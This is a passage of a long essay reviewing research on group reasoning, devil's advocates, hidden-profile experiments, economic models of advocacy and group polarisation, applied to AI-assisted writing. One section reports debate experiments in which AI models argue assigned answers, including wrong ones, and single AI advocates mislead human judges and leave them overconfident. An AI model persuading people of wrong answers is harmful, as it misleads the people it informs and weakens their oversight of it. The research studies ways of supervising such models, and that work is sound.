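On average, voting without discussion would have helped about as much as talking did. Discussion helped most with valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, perhaps because someone could show the others that the conclusion had to follow. It did not help with invalid arguments, on which groups scored slightly lower on average than individuals, though the difference could be due to chance.

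Massolo and colleagues found a clearer failure in a separate study of 239 students, about half of whom worked in groups. Individuals correctly rejected 61% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while groups rejected only 50% (*p* = 0.014). Their explanation is that people who believe a conclusion look for a way in which the premises and the conclusion could all be true. They can often find one even when the argument is invalid, and they wrongly take it as proof that the argument is valid. If everyone in the group believes the conclusion, several people are looking for such a way and nobody has a reason to object.

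This fits Mercier and Sperber's condition that argument can improve a group's reasoning only if its members disagree. It also supports Moshman's point, in a later chapter on argumentation, that groups can be less rational than their members.

The groups in Massolo and Traversi's first study were right 150 times out of 192, so a model predicting that they were always right would have matched 78.1% of their answers. Truth wins matched 78.6%, which is only one more answer. Massolo and Traversi judged it the best model because truth-supported wins matched 77.1% and the majority model matched 69.3%. When just one member had started with the right answer, the group adopted it only 27% of the time.

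That low figure does not refute the argument explanation, because each question had only two possible answers, so someone could be right by luck without being able to defend the answer. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by counting people as solvers only if they could also justify their answers.

In Massolo and Traversi's second study, 111 students judged syllogisms that concluded for or against abortion. Accuracy rose from 67% when students worked alone to 77% in groups, then fell to 73% when they worked alone again. The researchers concluded that the majority model described these groups better. They speculate that members may have argued for their stance on abortion instead of the logical answer.

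The evidence for this change from truth wins to majority rule is weak. In the second study, Massolo and Traversi report that the majority model accounted for 48.4% of the groups' correct answers and truth wins for 20.9%. But in 148 of the 153 cases where the group was right, at least one member started with the right answer. By the first study's method, truth wins would have matched at least 148 of all 200 answers (74%). Members who were alone in having the right answer also prevailed more often than in the first study, in 7 of 17 cases (41%).

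The types of mistake do not fit the explanation well either. Alone, students correctly rejected 77% of the invalid arguments for conclusions they opposed, but groups rejected only 65%. If groups had defended their members' stance, they should have rejected more of these arguments. The students did no better afterwards (61%), so they may have learned the mistake from one another. Groups became better at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions their members liked, from 62% to 75%.

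The sample also limits what we can conclude from the study about political disagreement. 92% of the students supported abortion rights, and 68% of the groups had no opponent, so nobody in those groups could have argued sincerely for the other side. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the same problems twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Lifts, goals and lost fingers

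Most of these experiments used students and small groups. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns, in groups of about 20 to more than 200. Participants worked on one problem alone for five minutes and then discussed it with the people sitting around them.

On the two logic problems, the results were much like those from Lyon. After discussion, correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Linda problem and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat and ball problem. The number of groups in which most members had the right answer rose from 2 of 13 to all 13.

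On factual questions, people could offer evidence but not proof. Some groups estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73), and others the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup (145). After discussion, the average person's error fell from 55 to 48 lifts and from 96 to 52 goals. People moved towards the right answer more than towards their group's initial average, so they were doing more than averaging their estimates.

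But better individual guesses do not always produce a better group estimate. Suppose three people guess 95, 145 and 195 goals when the correct answer is 145. Their average is right, although two of them are off by 50. If discussion changes the guesses to 125, 145 and 165, two guesses improve but the average stays the same. Similarly, the groups' averages did not consistently improve on the World Cup question. On the question about lifts, most people had guessed too low, and discussion brought all six groups' averages closer to the truth.

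Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation someone should receive for losing a little finger at work, or for finding they had eaten earthworms in a restaurant meal. Neither question has a correct answer, and the researchers drew no strong conclusion from the replies. Yet these questions are the most like a dispute over a library and a swimming pool. Discussion might still improve such decisions by bringing out facts people had overlooked, but researchers could not measure that improvement by counting correct answers.

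### One argument or both

All these experiments tested whether discussion helps, but none compared groups of advocates with groups whose members gave both sides. So a higher score on the card task is not evidence that an advocate for closing the high street would improve the council's discussion more than a neutral writer would, though the advocate may do so.

One of the control experiments by Trouche and colleagues comes closest to comparing one-sided with two-sided argument, and the share of people who switched answers was almost the same. In the main version of the puzzle about Linda, people read only an argument against their answer, and 39% of those who were wrong switched. In the control, 60 people read an argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Of the 50 who had given the usual wrong answer, 21 (42%) switched.

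This result should reassure people who prefer balanced writing, at least for problems with a provable answer. A text can include both arguments without weakening the good one, as long as it keeps the steps that make the good one work. But the result compares separate samples, and most readers had already thought of the extra argument. It also covers only what readers do with the arguments they receive, not whether people search harder for arguments when they have a side to defend.

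Existing transcripts could provide some evidence about that. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) used 500 dialogues from small online groups discussing the card task to study how differences in thinking affect a group's success. Researchers could label each message as arguing for one choice of cards or considering several, then check which groups found the A and the 7. They would have to compare groups that began with more members who had already solved the task separately, because people who already know the answer have good reason to argue only for that answer.

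## Sincere dissenters, assigned advocates and neutral investigators

A group that wants to hear the case against its first choice can get it from a member who disagrees, someone it appoints to disagree, or one person who investigates both sides. In experiments, members who sincerely disagree have done the most to get people to think of new ideas and share what they know. Appointed advocates seem to do less for a group's own thinking, but they help people judge claims. One neutral investigator could be enough, provided that person has a reason to search both sides and reports everything they find. An AI assistant that writes a single neutral text has the same role.

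### A request to disagree

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against people proposed for sainthood. It abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the essayist Christopher Hitchens, a real critic who had called her a fraud, to make his case. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) and suspects that Hitchens's attack still led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

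Nemeth and several colleagues compared real dissenters with devil's advocates in two experiments. In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They chose from eight ranges, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. But the researchers had scripted the messages that participants received.

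Some participants read that everyone else in their group agreed with them. Others read that one member, person B, wanted a much higher sum, and believed either that this was B's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, apparently because the appointed critic led them to rehearse their own arguments.

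Perhaps the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what B really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this possibility in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In every group that had a dissenter, she was working with the researchers and typed the same scripted objections. In one of these conditions she simply disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either knew that she agreed with her script, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know her opinion.

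The participants then wrote as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality. Only the real dissenter led people to think of more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate had no significant effect, and it made no difference whether the advocate believed her own arguments.

The most informative comparison is between the real dissenter and the devil's advocate who believed her script. Both women used the same words, and everyone knew that both meant them. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to object, so the benefit came from an objection that somebody had chosen to make. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot hope to change the mind of someone playing a part.

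Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached a better decision. A longer list of solutions may contain no better solution than a short one, and people who think about an injury claim in a balanced way can still settle on the wrong sum. Real dissenters normally know why they disagree and can answer questions about it. The scripts also took away that advantage, so the experiments may understate what a sincere opponent adds to a meeting.

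These results matter for AI-assisted writing because a reader's response to an argument seems to depend on who appears to hold it. If a resident who opposes closing the high street has an assistant write a forceful letter, the councillors who read it still see a real dissenter. If the council's chairman asks the assistant for objections, the councillors will know that nobody in particular holds them. If the resident sends a neutral letter instead, the councillors get the objections but don't see that the resident opposes the closure. Nemeth and colleagues did not test a neutral document, but if it has the same effect as an appointed critic, it will do little to make readers reconsider.

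### Compared with no critic at all

A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk is more favourable to devil's advocates. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), the review found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

The two findings are compatible. Schwenk asked whether a devil's advocate is better than none, and Nemeth and colleagues mainly asked whether one is as good as a real dissenter. Schwenk also looked at the quality of judgements, whereas Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts and solutions. An appointed critic could improve a decision by pointing out a flaw that everyone else had missed, without making the others more inventive.

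This research usually used an expert's unchallenged advice as the comparison. In a paper on groups that meet in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk report that groups did better with either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry than with such advice. In dialectical inquiry, the critic proposes a rival plan as well as attacking the first one.

People who ask an AI assistant what to do and get one confident recommendation are much like the groups that heard only an expert. Adding the case against the recommendation should help them, even if everyone knows the assistant would have argued the opposite if asked. This is a reason to prefer a balanced text over a one-sided text that nobody challenges, but not over one that a colleague is about to attack.

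Disagreement also has drawbacks. De Dreu and Weingart report that teams decide better when their members disagree before the discussion, but that this benefit quickly disappears as the conflict intensifies. An assistant that removed the insults from an angry memo but kept its objections would therefore help the group. The AI assistance studied by Röttger and colleagues came close to doing this, since readers found the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs friendlier and less angry but no less firm.

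### Three students choose a pilot

In a hidden profile, each member's share of the information points to a worse option, so the group can find the best one only by combining what its members know. Stasser and Titus invented the design for their 1985 experiment. In it, 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the researchers had divided it among the members.

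Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used the design to test whether disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong. Students in groups of three had to choose a long-distance pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes of similar importance, all either clearly good (such as being able to concentrate for long periods) or clearly bad (such as having a reputation as a know-it-all). Each student saw only six of the ten.

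| | Candidate C | Each of the other three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three students saw | 1 good, 3 bad | 4 good |
| Facts that only one student saw | 6 good | 6 bad |
| What any one student saw | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| All the facts | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

C is the best candidate but doesn't look like it from one student's share of the facts. In trials beforehand, 87% of students who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one share.

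The students studied their facts for 25 minutes, wrote down which candidate they preferred, and handed back their sheets. The researchers then used these preferences to form groups. They told the groups that each member had some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group had to decide unanimously, with no fixed time limit. The table covers the 135 groups in the analysis.

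| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had seen all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups succeeded about as often when their members had split two against one (44%) as when they had three different favourites (43%), so one person's disagreement was apparently enough.

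The 26% matters most here, because those groups reached the right candidate through discussion even though no member had preferred that candidate at the start. The "truth wins" pattern, in which a member who has the right answer convinces the others, cannot explain their success.

They did so mostly by talking for longer. Groups with any disagreement discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed took 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members named their favourites, found they had all picked the same person, and stopped. People who disagreed had to give reasons, and in doing so they brought up more about candidate C.

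The evidence for this benefit is modest. A gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would arise by chance about one time in 23 (*p* = 0.044). In the 1985 experiment, groups with conflicting information did no better than the others (12% against 24%), although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that few of those groups disagreed in the way the researchers intended. The 62% is also hard to interpret because the researchers could not choose at random who would prefer C. Students who picked C after seeing facts that made it look unpromising may have been unusually good at weighing evidence.

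*Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment with appointed critics on this kind of problem. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see. Together with Schwenk's review, the experiment makes it hard to argue that only sincere dissent helps.

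### What one-sided notes would leave out

The students in these groups disagreed, but they were not strict advocates. People tended to repeat facts that supported their own favourite, but this tendency was weaker in groups that disagreed than in groups that agreed. The groups that disagreed scored 0.54 and those that agreed scored 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 means no such tendency and 1 means that people repeated only facts supporting their favourite.

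The researchers' table of facts lets us work out what would have happened if the students had exchanged written notes instead. A strict advocate's note would list every good fact about their own candidate, every bad fact about the others, and nothing else. A complete neutral note would list everything the writer had seen. A generic neutral note would list only what everybody already knew.

| Notes the group receives | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Candidate D |
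|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three complete neutral notes | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| Strict advocates for A, B and D | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| Strict advocates for A, B and C | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 3 good, 3 bad | 6 bad |
| Generic neutral notes | 4 good | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad | 4 good |

With complete, neutral notes, each group would have been in the same position as the 19 groups that all chose correctly. With strict advocates for A, B and D, the best candidate, C, looks the worst because nobody has a motive to mention anything good about C. Even an advocate for C only brings C level with A and B, because the other two students don't mention the good facts they have seen about C.

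Generic neutral notes are no better. They make C look clearly worse than the others, and they would also hide the students' disagreement, which kept the real groups talking. A neutral text is therefore the best contribution to a problem like this if it includes what only its writer knows, and one of the worst if it doesn't. An assistant that drafts a balanced text from general knowledge writes the generic kind, but it could write a complete one if it first collected each member's unusual facts.

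Advocates do badly in this calculation partly because the researchers handed out the facts, so nobody could find more by searching harder. An advocate should have the advantage when people have to search for reasons.

Students who had read the notes would also remember their own six facts about C, and could mention them once asked. Most real disputes have no candidate C either. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, asked students to write a joint statement on a political topic with no right answer. Some groups agreed at the start and others did not, and each condition had 12 groups of four. The researchers rated each statement from 1 to 7 for how well it recognised different perspectives and related them to one another.

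They illustrate the scale with the question of whether people should have to work for the state in return for welfare. Flatly rejecting the idea scores 1. Granting that forced work is a problem but pointing out that most people have to earn their living scores 3. Saying the answer should depend on a recipient's circumstances scores 5, because it relates the two considerations.

Disagreement helped groups recognise more perspectives, but it was not enough to make them relate those perspectives to one another. The highest scores came from groups that disagreed and also followed a procedure in which two members began, the others joined one at a time, and the group summed up the discussion before each newcomer arrived. A plain list of pros and cons from an assistant would score about 3, so it could provide roughly what disagreement did here, but it would not relate the perspectives. However,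 the score rates only the text, so a group that pasted in a more sophisticated paragraph would score high even if its members had not thought about the issue.

### Paying someone to search both sides

Courts divide the search for evidence in two main ways. In adversarial procedures, each side's lawyer looks for evidence and presents it, while in inquisitorial procedures a judge or other official investigates both sides. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason for preferring the adversarial arrangement that does not depend on psychology. The investigators in their model work for pay and are neither biased nor lazy. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model as follows:

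A decision-maker can choose A, B or the status quo. For example, a council can close its high street to cars (A), add parking (B), or leave the street alone. The variable θA is −1 if there is a good case for closure and 0 otherwise, and θB is 1 if there is a good case for parking and 0 otherwise. The council wants A if the two add up to −1, B if they add up to 1, and the status quo if they add up to 0, either because neither case is good or because both are and they cancel out.

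Each case exists with probability α. Investigating one takes effort *K*, and if the case exists, the investigator finds proof of it with probability *q*. The chance of finding proof is then *x* = α*q*. The council cannot check how hard anyone worked or base a contract on the quality of evidence, so it can tie pay only to its final decision.

The council keeps the status quo when an investigator finds proof on both sides, and also when the investigator finds nothing. So it can't reward an investigator for finding proof on both sides without also rewarding one who found nothing, even one who never looked.

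With α = 0.5, *q* = 0.8 and *K* = £240, *x* is 0.4. If the council hires two advocates, it can promise each a fee *w*, payable only if it adopts that advocate's side. An advocate who searches wins if they find proof and the other doesn't, with probability *x*(1 − *x*), or 0.24. A fee of £1,000 gives an expected payment of £240, just enough to cover the effort *K*. Both advocates search, and the council expects to pay £480 in total.

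Now suppose the council hires one neutral investigator, who earns a fee whenever the council changes the street in either direction. The net gain in the table is the investigator's expected fee minus the cost of the effort.

| Sides searched | Chance that the council changes the street | Net gain with a £1,000 fee | Net gain with a £3,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| One | 40% | £160 | £960 |
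| Both | 48% | £0 | £960 |

With a £1,000 fee, the investigator searches one side and stops. Searching the second side costs another £240 and raises the chance of a fee by only 8 percentage points, because any proof found there may cancel the proof already found. A second search is worthwhile only if *x*(1 − 2*x*)*w* is at least *K*. Here the fee would have to be at least £3,000. At that fee, the council would pay £1,440 on average, three times the cost of two advocates.

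If *x* is a half or more, no fee is high enough to get the investigator to search both sides. With *x* at 0.6, searching one side changes the decision 60% of the time and searching both changes it only 48% of the time, so the second search lowers the investigator's expected pay. The council can't solve the problem by also paying for the status quo, since the investigator could earn that fee without searching at all.

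Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, found the same difficulty in the laboratory. When success at one task made success at the other less likely, one person assigned both tasks was significantly less likely to put effort into both than two people assigned one each. This supports the economic argument for dividing a search, but it does not test whether a court learns more from two lawyers than from an investigating judge.

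The argument depends heavily on the assumption about pay. If the council could recognise good evidence and pay £600 for each proof, a neutral investigator would search both sides for an expected £480, the same as two advocates would cost. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that also allows contracts based on the information provided, still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents, so the assumption may not fully explain why advocates cost less.

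Few people are paid to write to their council, but many have a stake in what it decides. A shopkeeper who expects to lose customers already has a reward that depends on the decision, without the council having to pay it, whereas a resident who doesn't mind either way has no such reason to spend an evening on research. The model therefore gives the argumentative theory some support from outside psychology, since it explains why people with a side might search harder even if human reasoning had no bias.

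The model gives much less reason to worry about a neutral text that an AI assistant has researched. The assistant receives no fee when the street changes, and searching a second side takes it very little effort. The gap between £480 and £1,440 is proportional to *K*, so if *K* fell from £240 to £2.40, the council would save less than £10 by hiring advocates. The repetitive essays that Kim and colleagues collected must have a cause outside this model. But the person using the assistant still has to make an effort to remember the water main, ask a neighbour about the ambulances, or check a claim about trade, and the model's logic still applies to that effort.

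### When the other side has already found something

Beniers and colleagues noticed a weakness in the scheme with two advocates. Suppose the one for closure reports proof first, while both are still searching. The advocate for parking can no longer win, because even a good case for parking would only cancel the case for closure, and the council would leave the street alone. If the council pays only for victory, that advocate stops working, and the council never learns whether there was a good case for parking.

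The council could also pay both advocates when the status quo is kept, but they would then sometimes collect money for doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that the council does better to have them search in turn. If the first advocate has found proof for closure, the council promises the second £600 for returning the decision to the status quo. If the first has found nothing, it promises the second £600 for a decision in favour of parking. Either way, the second advocate has a 40% chance of the fee, which is just enough to make the search worthwhile.

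They compare this with European budgeting, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The drawback is that taking turns either takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

Letters to a council all arrive at about the same time, so their writers cannot adjust their search to what the other side has found. An assistant could help by writing a neutral text, published before the letters are due, that sets out the best known case for each option. Residents could then see which arguments they needed to answer, and those who disagreed would know where to look. Advocates could build on the text, and it would do harm only if people stopped searching once they had read it.

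### Evidence that an advocate keeps back

In this version of the model, investigators can't forge or hide evidence. Real advocates can hide it, and their reward gives them a motive to do so. An advocate for closure who finds a strong argument for parking will keep quiet. In the numerical example, the other advocate would find that argument 80% of the time, so the council would never hear it the remaining 20%. A neutral investigator paid for each proof would have reported it.

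Competition limits the damage from withheld information, but only if an opponent has that information too. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, which found that a naive decision-maker, one who doesn't wonder what people are holding back, is more likely to receive information when several parties have conflicting interests. But in the hidden-profile calculation, the good facts about candidate C stayed hidden because everyone who knew one had a reason to leave it out.

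Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study the same trade-off with a single adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but starts with a different opinion. An adviser who thinks the decision-maker is mistaken has an extra reason to look for evidence that could change the decision-maker's mind. As their opinions move further apart, the adviser searches harder but also withholds more of the results. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little.

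The adviser in the model is sincere, so the model suggests a reason to prefer sincere dissenters that Nemeth's scripted experiments could not detect. A person who really thinks the council is wrong will look for evidence, while a devil's advocate with no opinion may settle for whatever objections come to mind. The model also favors mild opponents over the most extreme partisans. The ideal contributor searches because they disagree and reports most of what they find.

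As the argumentative theory also implies, softening such a person's letter would do the least harm after the search was over, as long as the edit removed no evidence. Softening the letter might even help if the assistant asked the writer for facts against their own position.

### One AI advocate or two

Experiments with AI advocates come closest to the choice a reader now faces. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had checked the 121 claims against scientific papers. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks.

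The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, discussed the question with AI for three rounds, and then answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, argued for opposite answers. In what the researchers call consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. In both cases, the judges could question the AI, and the AI had sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

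Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single advocate, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference, because a single advocate lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%. Sceptics also answered correctly more often with debate than with a single advocate (69% against 64%), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The average for the single advocate conceals two very different results, which the researchers' detailed figures make it possible to separate.

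| What the judges heard | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advocates | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| One advocate for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One advocate for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A single advocate did better than a debate when it argued for the right answer and far worse when it argued for the wrong one. By these figures, a single advocate would beat a debate if it argued for the right answer more than about 70% of the time. An assistant that investigated each claim impartially and then argued for its conclusion might well exceed that rate on questions with a known answer. On questions where nobody can say how often the assistant is right, a debate is safer.

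The same figures give mixed support to the idea that listeners are demanding. When the single advocate argued against a judge's wrong answer, the judge ended up with the right one 75% of the time. Good arguments were more persuasive than bad ones, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but judges still abandoned a right answer 51% of the time when they heard only a skilful argument against it.

Judges were also too confident, especially after hearing one advocate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates. After hearing a single advocate they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

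*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts (2023)* describes an earlier experiment in which people as well as AI models acted as advocates. The judges answered questions about a story, and the advocates quoted from it to support the answers they were arguing for.

| Advocates | Judges' accuracy with two opposed advocates | With one advocate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI models | 78% | 80% |

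Debate helped when the advocates were people but not when they were AI. One reason is that the AI models of the time were bad at defending wrong answers, so a judge who heard only one of them was unlikely to be misled, whereas dishonest human advocates fooled the judges 40% of the time. The AI debaters also wasted much of their space, since 35% of the material they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. An opponent is therefore most valuable when the advocate can argue well for a wrong answer. Today's models argue much better than those of 2023, so hearing only one of them is riskier.

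These AI debaters were purely assigned advocates, arguing whichever side the researchers gave them, yet they still made people's judgements more accurate. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that only authentic dissent works, but it fits a narrower one. Sincerity may matter more when people have to come up with their own ideas or defend a position against a colleague than when they only have to choose between two cases that others have prepared. The judges only had to choose, which made them more like the bystanders who Mill thought would learn from a clash of opinions.

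Neither experiment included a single adviser who set out both sides. The lone advocate's poor results are therefore evidence against one-sided text that goes unanswered, and a balanced text by one assistant might have worked as well as the debate. Judges would still have learned what was wrong with the bad argument, which is probably much of what the second debater contributed. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges also read six speeches in a debate but only three from a single advocate, so some of the benefit of debate may have come from having more to read.

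Each debater could reply to the argument the other had just made, and the judge could question either of them about it. Someone writing a balanced text alone gets no such replies, and if they overlook a flaw in one side's case, they will probably leave it out of their summary of the other side too.

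## What happens when one side goes unanswered?

One-sided advocacy does the most harm in a group that already agrees. After a discussion, members of a like-minded group often hold a more extreme version of their original view, a shift called group polarisation. Psychologists discovered it in the 1960s, when they asked people to choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a bigger reward. Groups took more risks than their members had alone, which surprised researchers who had expected groups to be cautious. According to the textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), later studies found that groups that leaned towards caution became more cautious after discussion.

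### New arguments for the same side

In the 1970s the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained this shift with persuasive arguments theory, which holds that people's opinions depend on the arguments they know. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments a member hasn't heard yet support the side everyone already favours, so each member hears new reasons for it and moves further towards it.

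In the high street example, suppose a person's support for closing the street equals the share of their known reasons that favour it. Each of four supporters knows the two obvious reasons on each side, plus a less obvious reason for closure that the others don't know. Three of their five reasons favour closure, so their support is 60%. After they tell one another all their reasons, including those against, everyone knows six reasons for closure and two against. Support rises to 75%, although nobody hid anything or judged a reason unfairly.

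| Who shares reasons | Support before | Reasons known afterwards | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supporters | 60% | 6 for, 2 against | 75% |
| Two supporters and two opponents | 60% and 40% | 4 for, 4 against | 50% |
| Four supporters, in letters that give only the obvious reasons | 60% | 3 for, 2 against | 60% |
| Four supporters, who also read all six reasons against | 60% | 6 for, 6 against | 50% |

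The generic letters in the third row prevent polarisation only because nobody learns anything from them.

A rival explanation is social comparison, which can work without anyone hearing an argument. People like to think they hold their group's values more firmly than the average member does. When they find out where the others stand, some discover that they are only average, so they take a more extreme position to put themselves above the average again.

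Both explanations predict that like-minded groups will polarise. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, in which the predictions differed. The researchers formed groups with two opposed camps of similar size. The camps should have moved further apart if social comparison were the main cause of polarisation, but closer together if arguments were, because each camp would hear reasons it lacked, as in the table's second row. The gap narrowed a great deal, though less on popular topics, perhaps because people already knew the other side's arguments. The usual polarisation also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

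Daniel Isenberg compared the two causes in a 1986 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. The average correlation with the shift in opinion was 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Squaring these figures suggests that arguments accounted for roughly 56% of the variation and comparison for 19%, although the two overlap. Isenberg concluded that persuasion and comparison are separate processes but almost always occur together outside the laboratory. Burnstein and Vinokur had gone further in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, defending the view that arguments alone were an adequate explanation.

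Repetition also contributes to polarisation. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people in a group talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A group can therefore polarise even when it has few arguments to draw on. If an assistant gave every supporter of closure the same three reasons, they could still become firmer in their position by repeating those reasons to one another.

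### Sunstein's law and a reply

In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "the law of group polarization", the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another, and argued that it was a reason to distrust discussion. In one of his examples, a group of moderately feminist women become more strongly feminist after such a discussion. He attributed the shift to social pressure and a limited pool of arguments skewed towards one side. He thought a group's decision after discussion could be far worse than the median of its members' earlier opinions.

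Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, reply that the problem is a lack of opposition. They say that people deliberate only when they genuinely consider arguments for and against something, and that like-minded people who reinforce one another are merely having a discussion. They add that reasoning by oneself doesn't solve this, because a lone thinker also has a limited pool of arguments.

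They also doubt that supplying the missing information would be enough. They argue that if everyone's bias points the same way, even full information may not make a group less extreme, but members with opposed biases will find many of the missing arguments themselves. This directly challenges balanced writing, because it implies that a fair briefing might do little for a group of people who all want the street closed.

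The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because a shared bias reduces the effect of the other side's reasons but removes it only if readers give those reasons no weight. Suppose the four supporters give each reason against closure half its proper weight. Their support starts at 75% (3 out of 4) and rises to 86% (6 out of 7) when they talk among themselves. If they also read all six reasons against, it falls to 67% (6 out of 9), below where it started.

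### Can the reply be wrong?

If a discussion counts as deliberation only when it turns out well, no result could count against deliberation. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, try to avoid this by defining deliberation as a loop in which one person makes an argument, a second person with a different opinion examines and answers it, and the first examines the answer. Observers could check a transcript for most of these steps.

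But they could not check all of them. By this definition, a listener who uses an argument only to prepare a rebuttal has not really evaluated it. If a mixed group argued at length and still became more extreme, a defender of the theory could always say that the group's members hadn't listened.

Researchers can test the theory if they decide in advance what counts as opposition. They can form groups from people whose opinions they already know, then see whether mixed groups polarise less than like-minded ones. The experiments on depolarisation support this prediction. Landemore and Mercier make the stronger claim that discussions polarise only when people don't properly weigh pros and cons. The divided groups in these experiments still polarised slightly, so the results support that claim only if the polarisation came from people who failed to weigh them.

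*Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) reports an experiment in Finland that randomly assigned people with permissive or restrictive attitudes to immigration to like-minded or mixed groups. All the groups had balanced information, a moderator and rules for discussion. People with restrictive attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, and participants learned similar amounts in both kinds of group.

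Landemore and Mercier can accept this result, because they say that like-minded people need not polarise if they weigh both sides. But it suggests that a group can weigh both sides with no opponents present, if it has fair information and someone to keep order. That favours balanced writing, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the moderators and rules.

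Another result is harder to reconcile with Mercier and Landemore's theory, which would lead us to expect like-minded groups to reinforce their starting views. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes an experiment in which 216 people, in like-minded or mixed groups, divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion consistently made their decisions more moderate and moved them towards standards of fairness. Perhaps everyone already knew the case for a fair division and needed no opponent to make it. But if the theory's defenders accept explanations like this after every awkward result, the theory will stop making predictions.

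The argumentative theory is therefore falsifiable as a claim about averages in groups that researchers assemble beforehand, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. The claim that proper deliberation does not polarise can't be tested until someone can measure whether deliberation is proper without looking at its outcome.

### Four people and a thermometer

Polarisation isn't always a mistake. If closing the high street is the best plan, supporters whose confidence in it rises from 60% to 75% have become more accurate. To find out whether a shared bias does harm, researchers need a question with a known answer.

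Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, asked 600 people, in groups of four, to estimate the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. Before each estimate, everyone saw a thermometer that was always accurate, though the researchers had told them it might not be. From the second round on, they also saw the other three members' previous estimates. Temperatures ranged from 50 to 250 with no unit, and people tended to guess too low (by 14 to 18 points on average in the first round), probably because the higher readings seemed too hot for a room.

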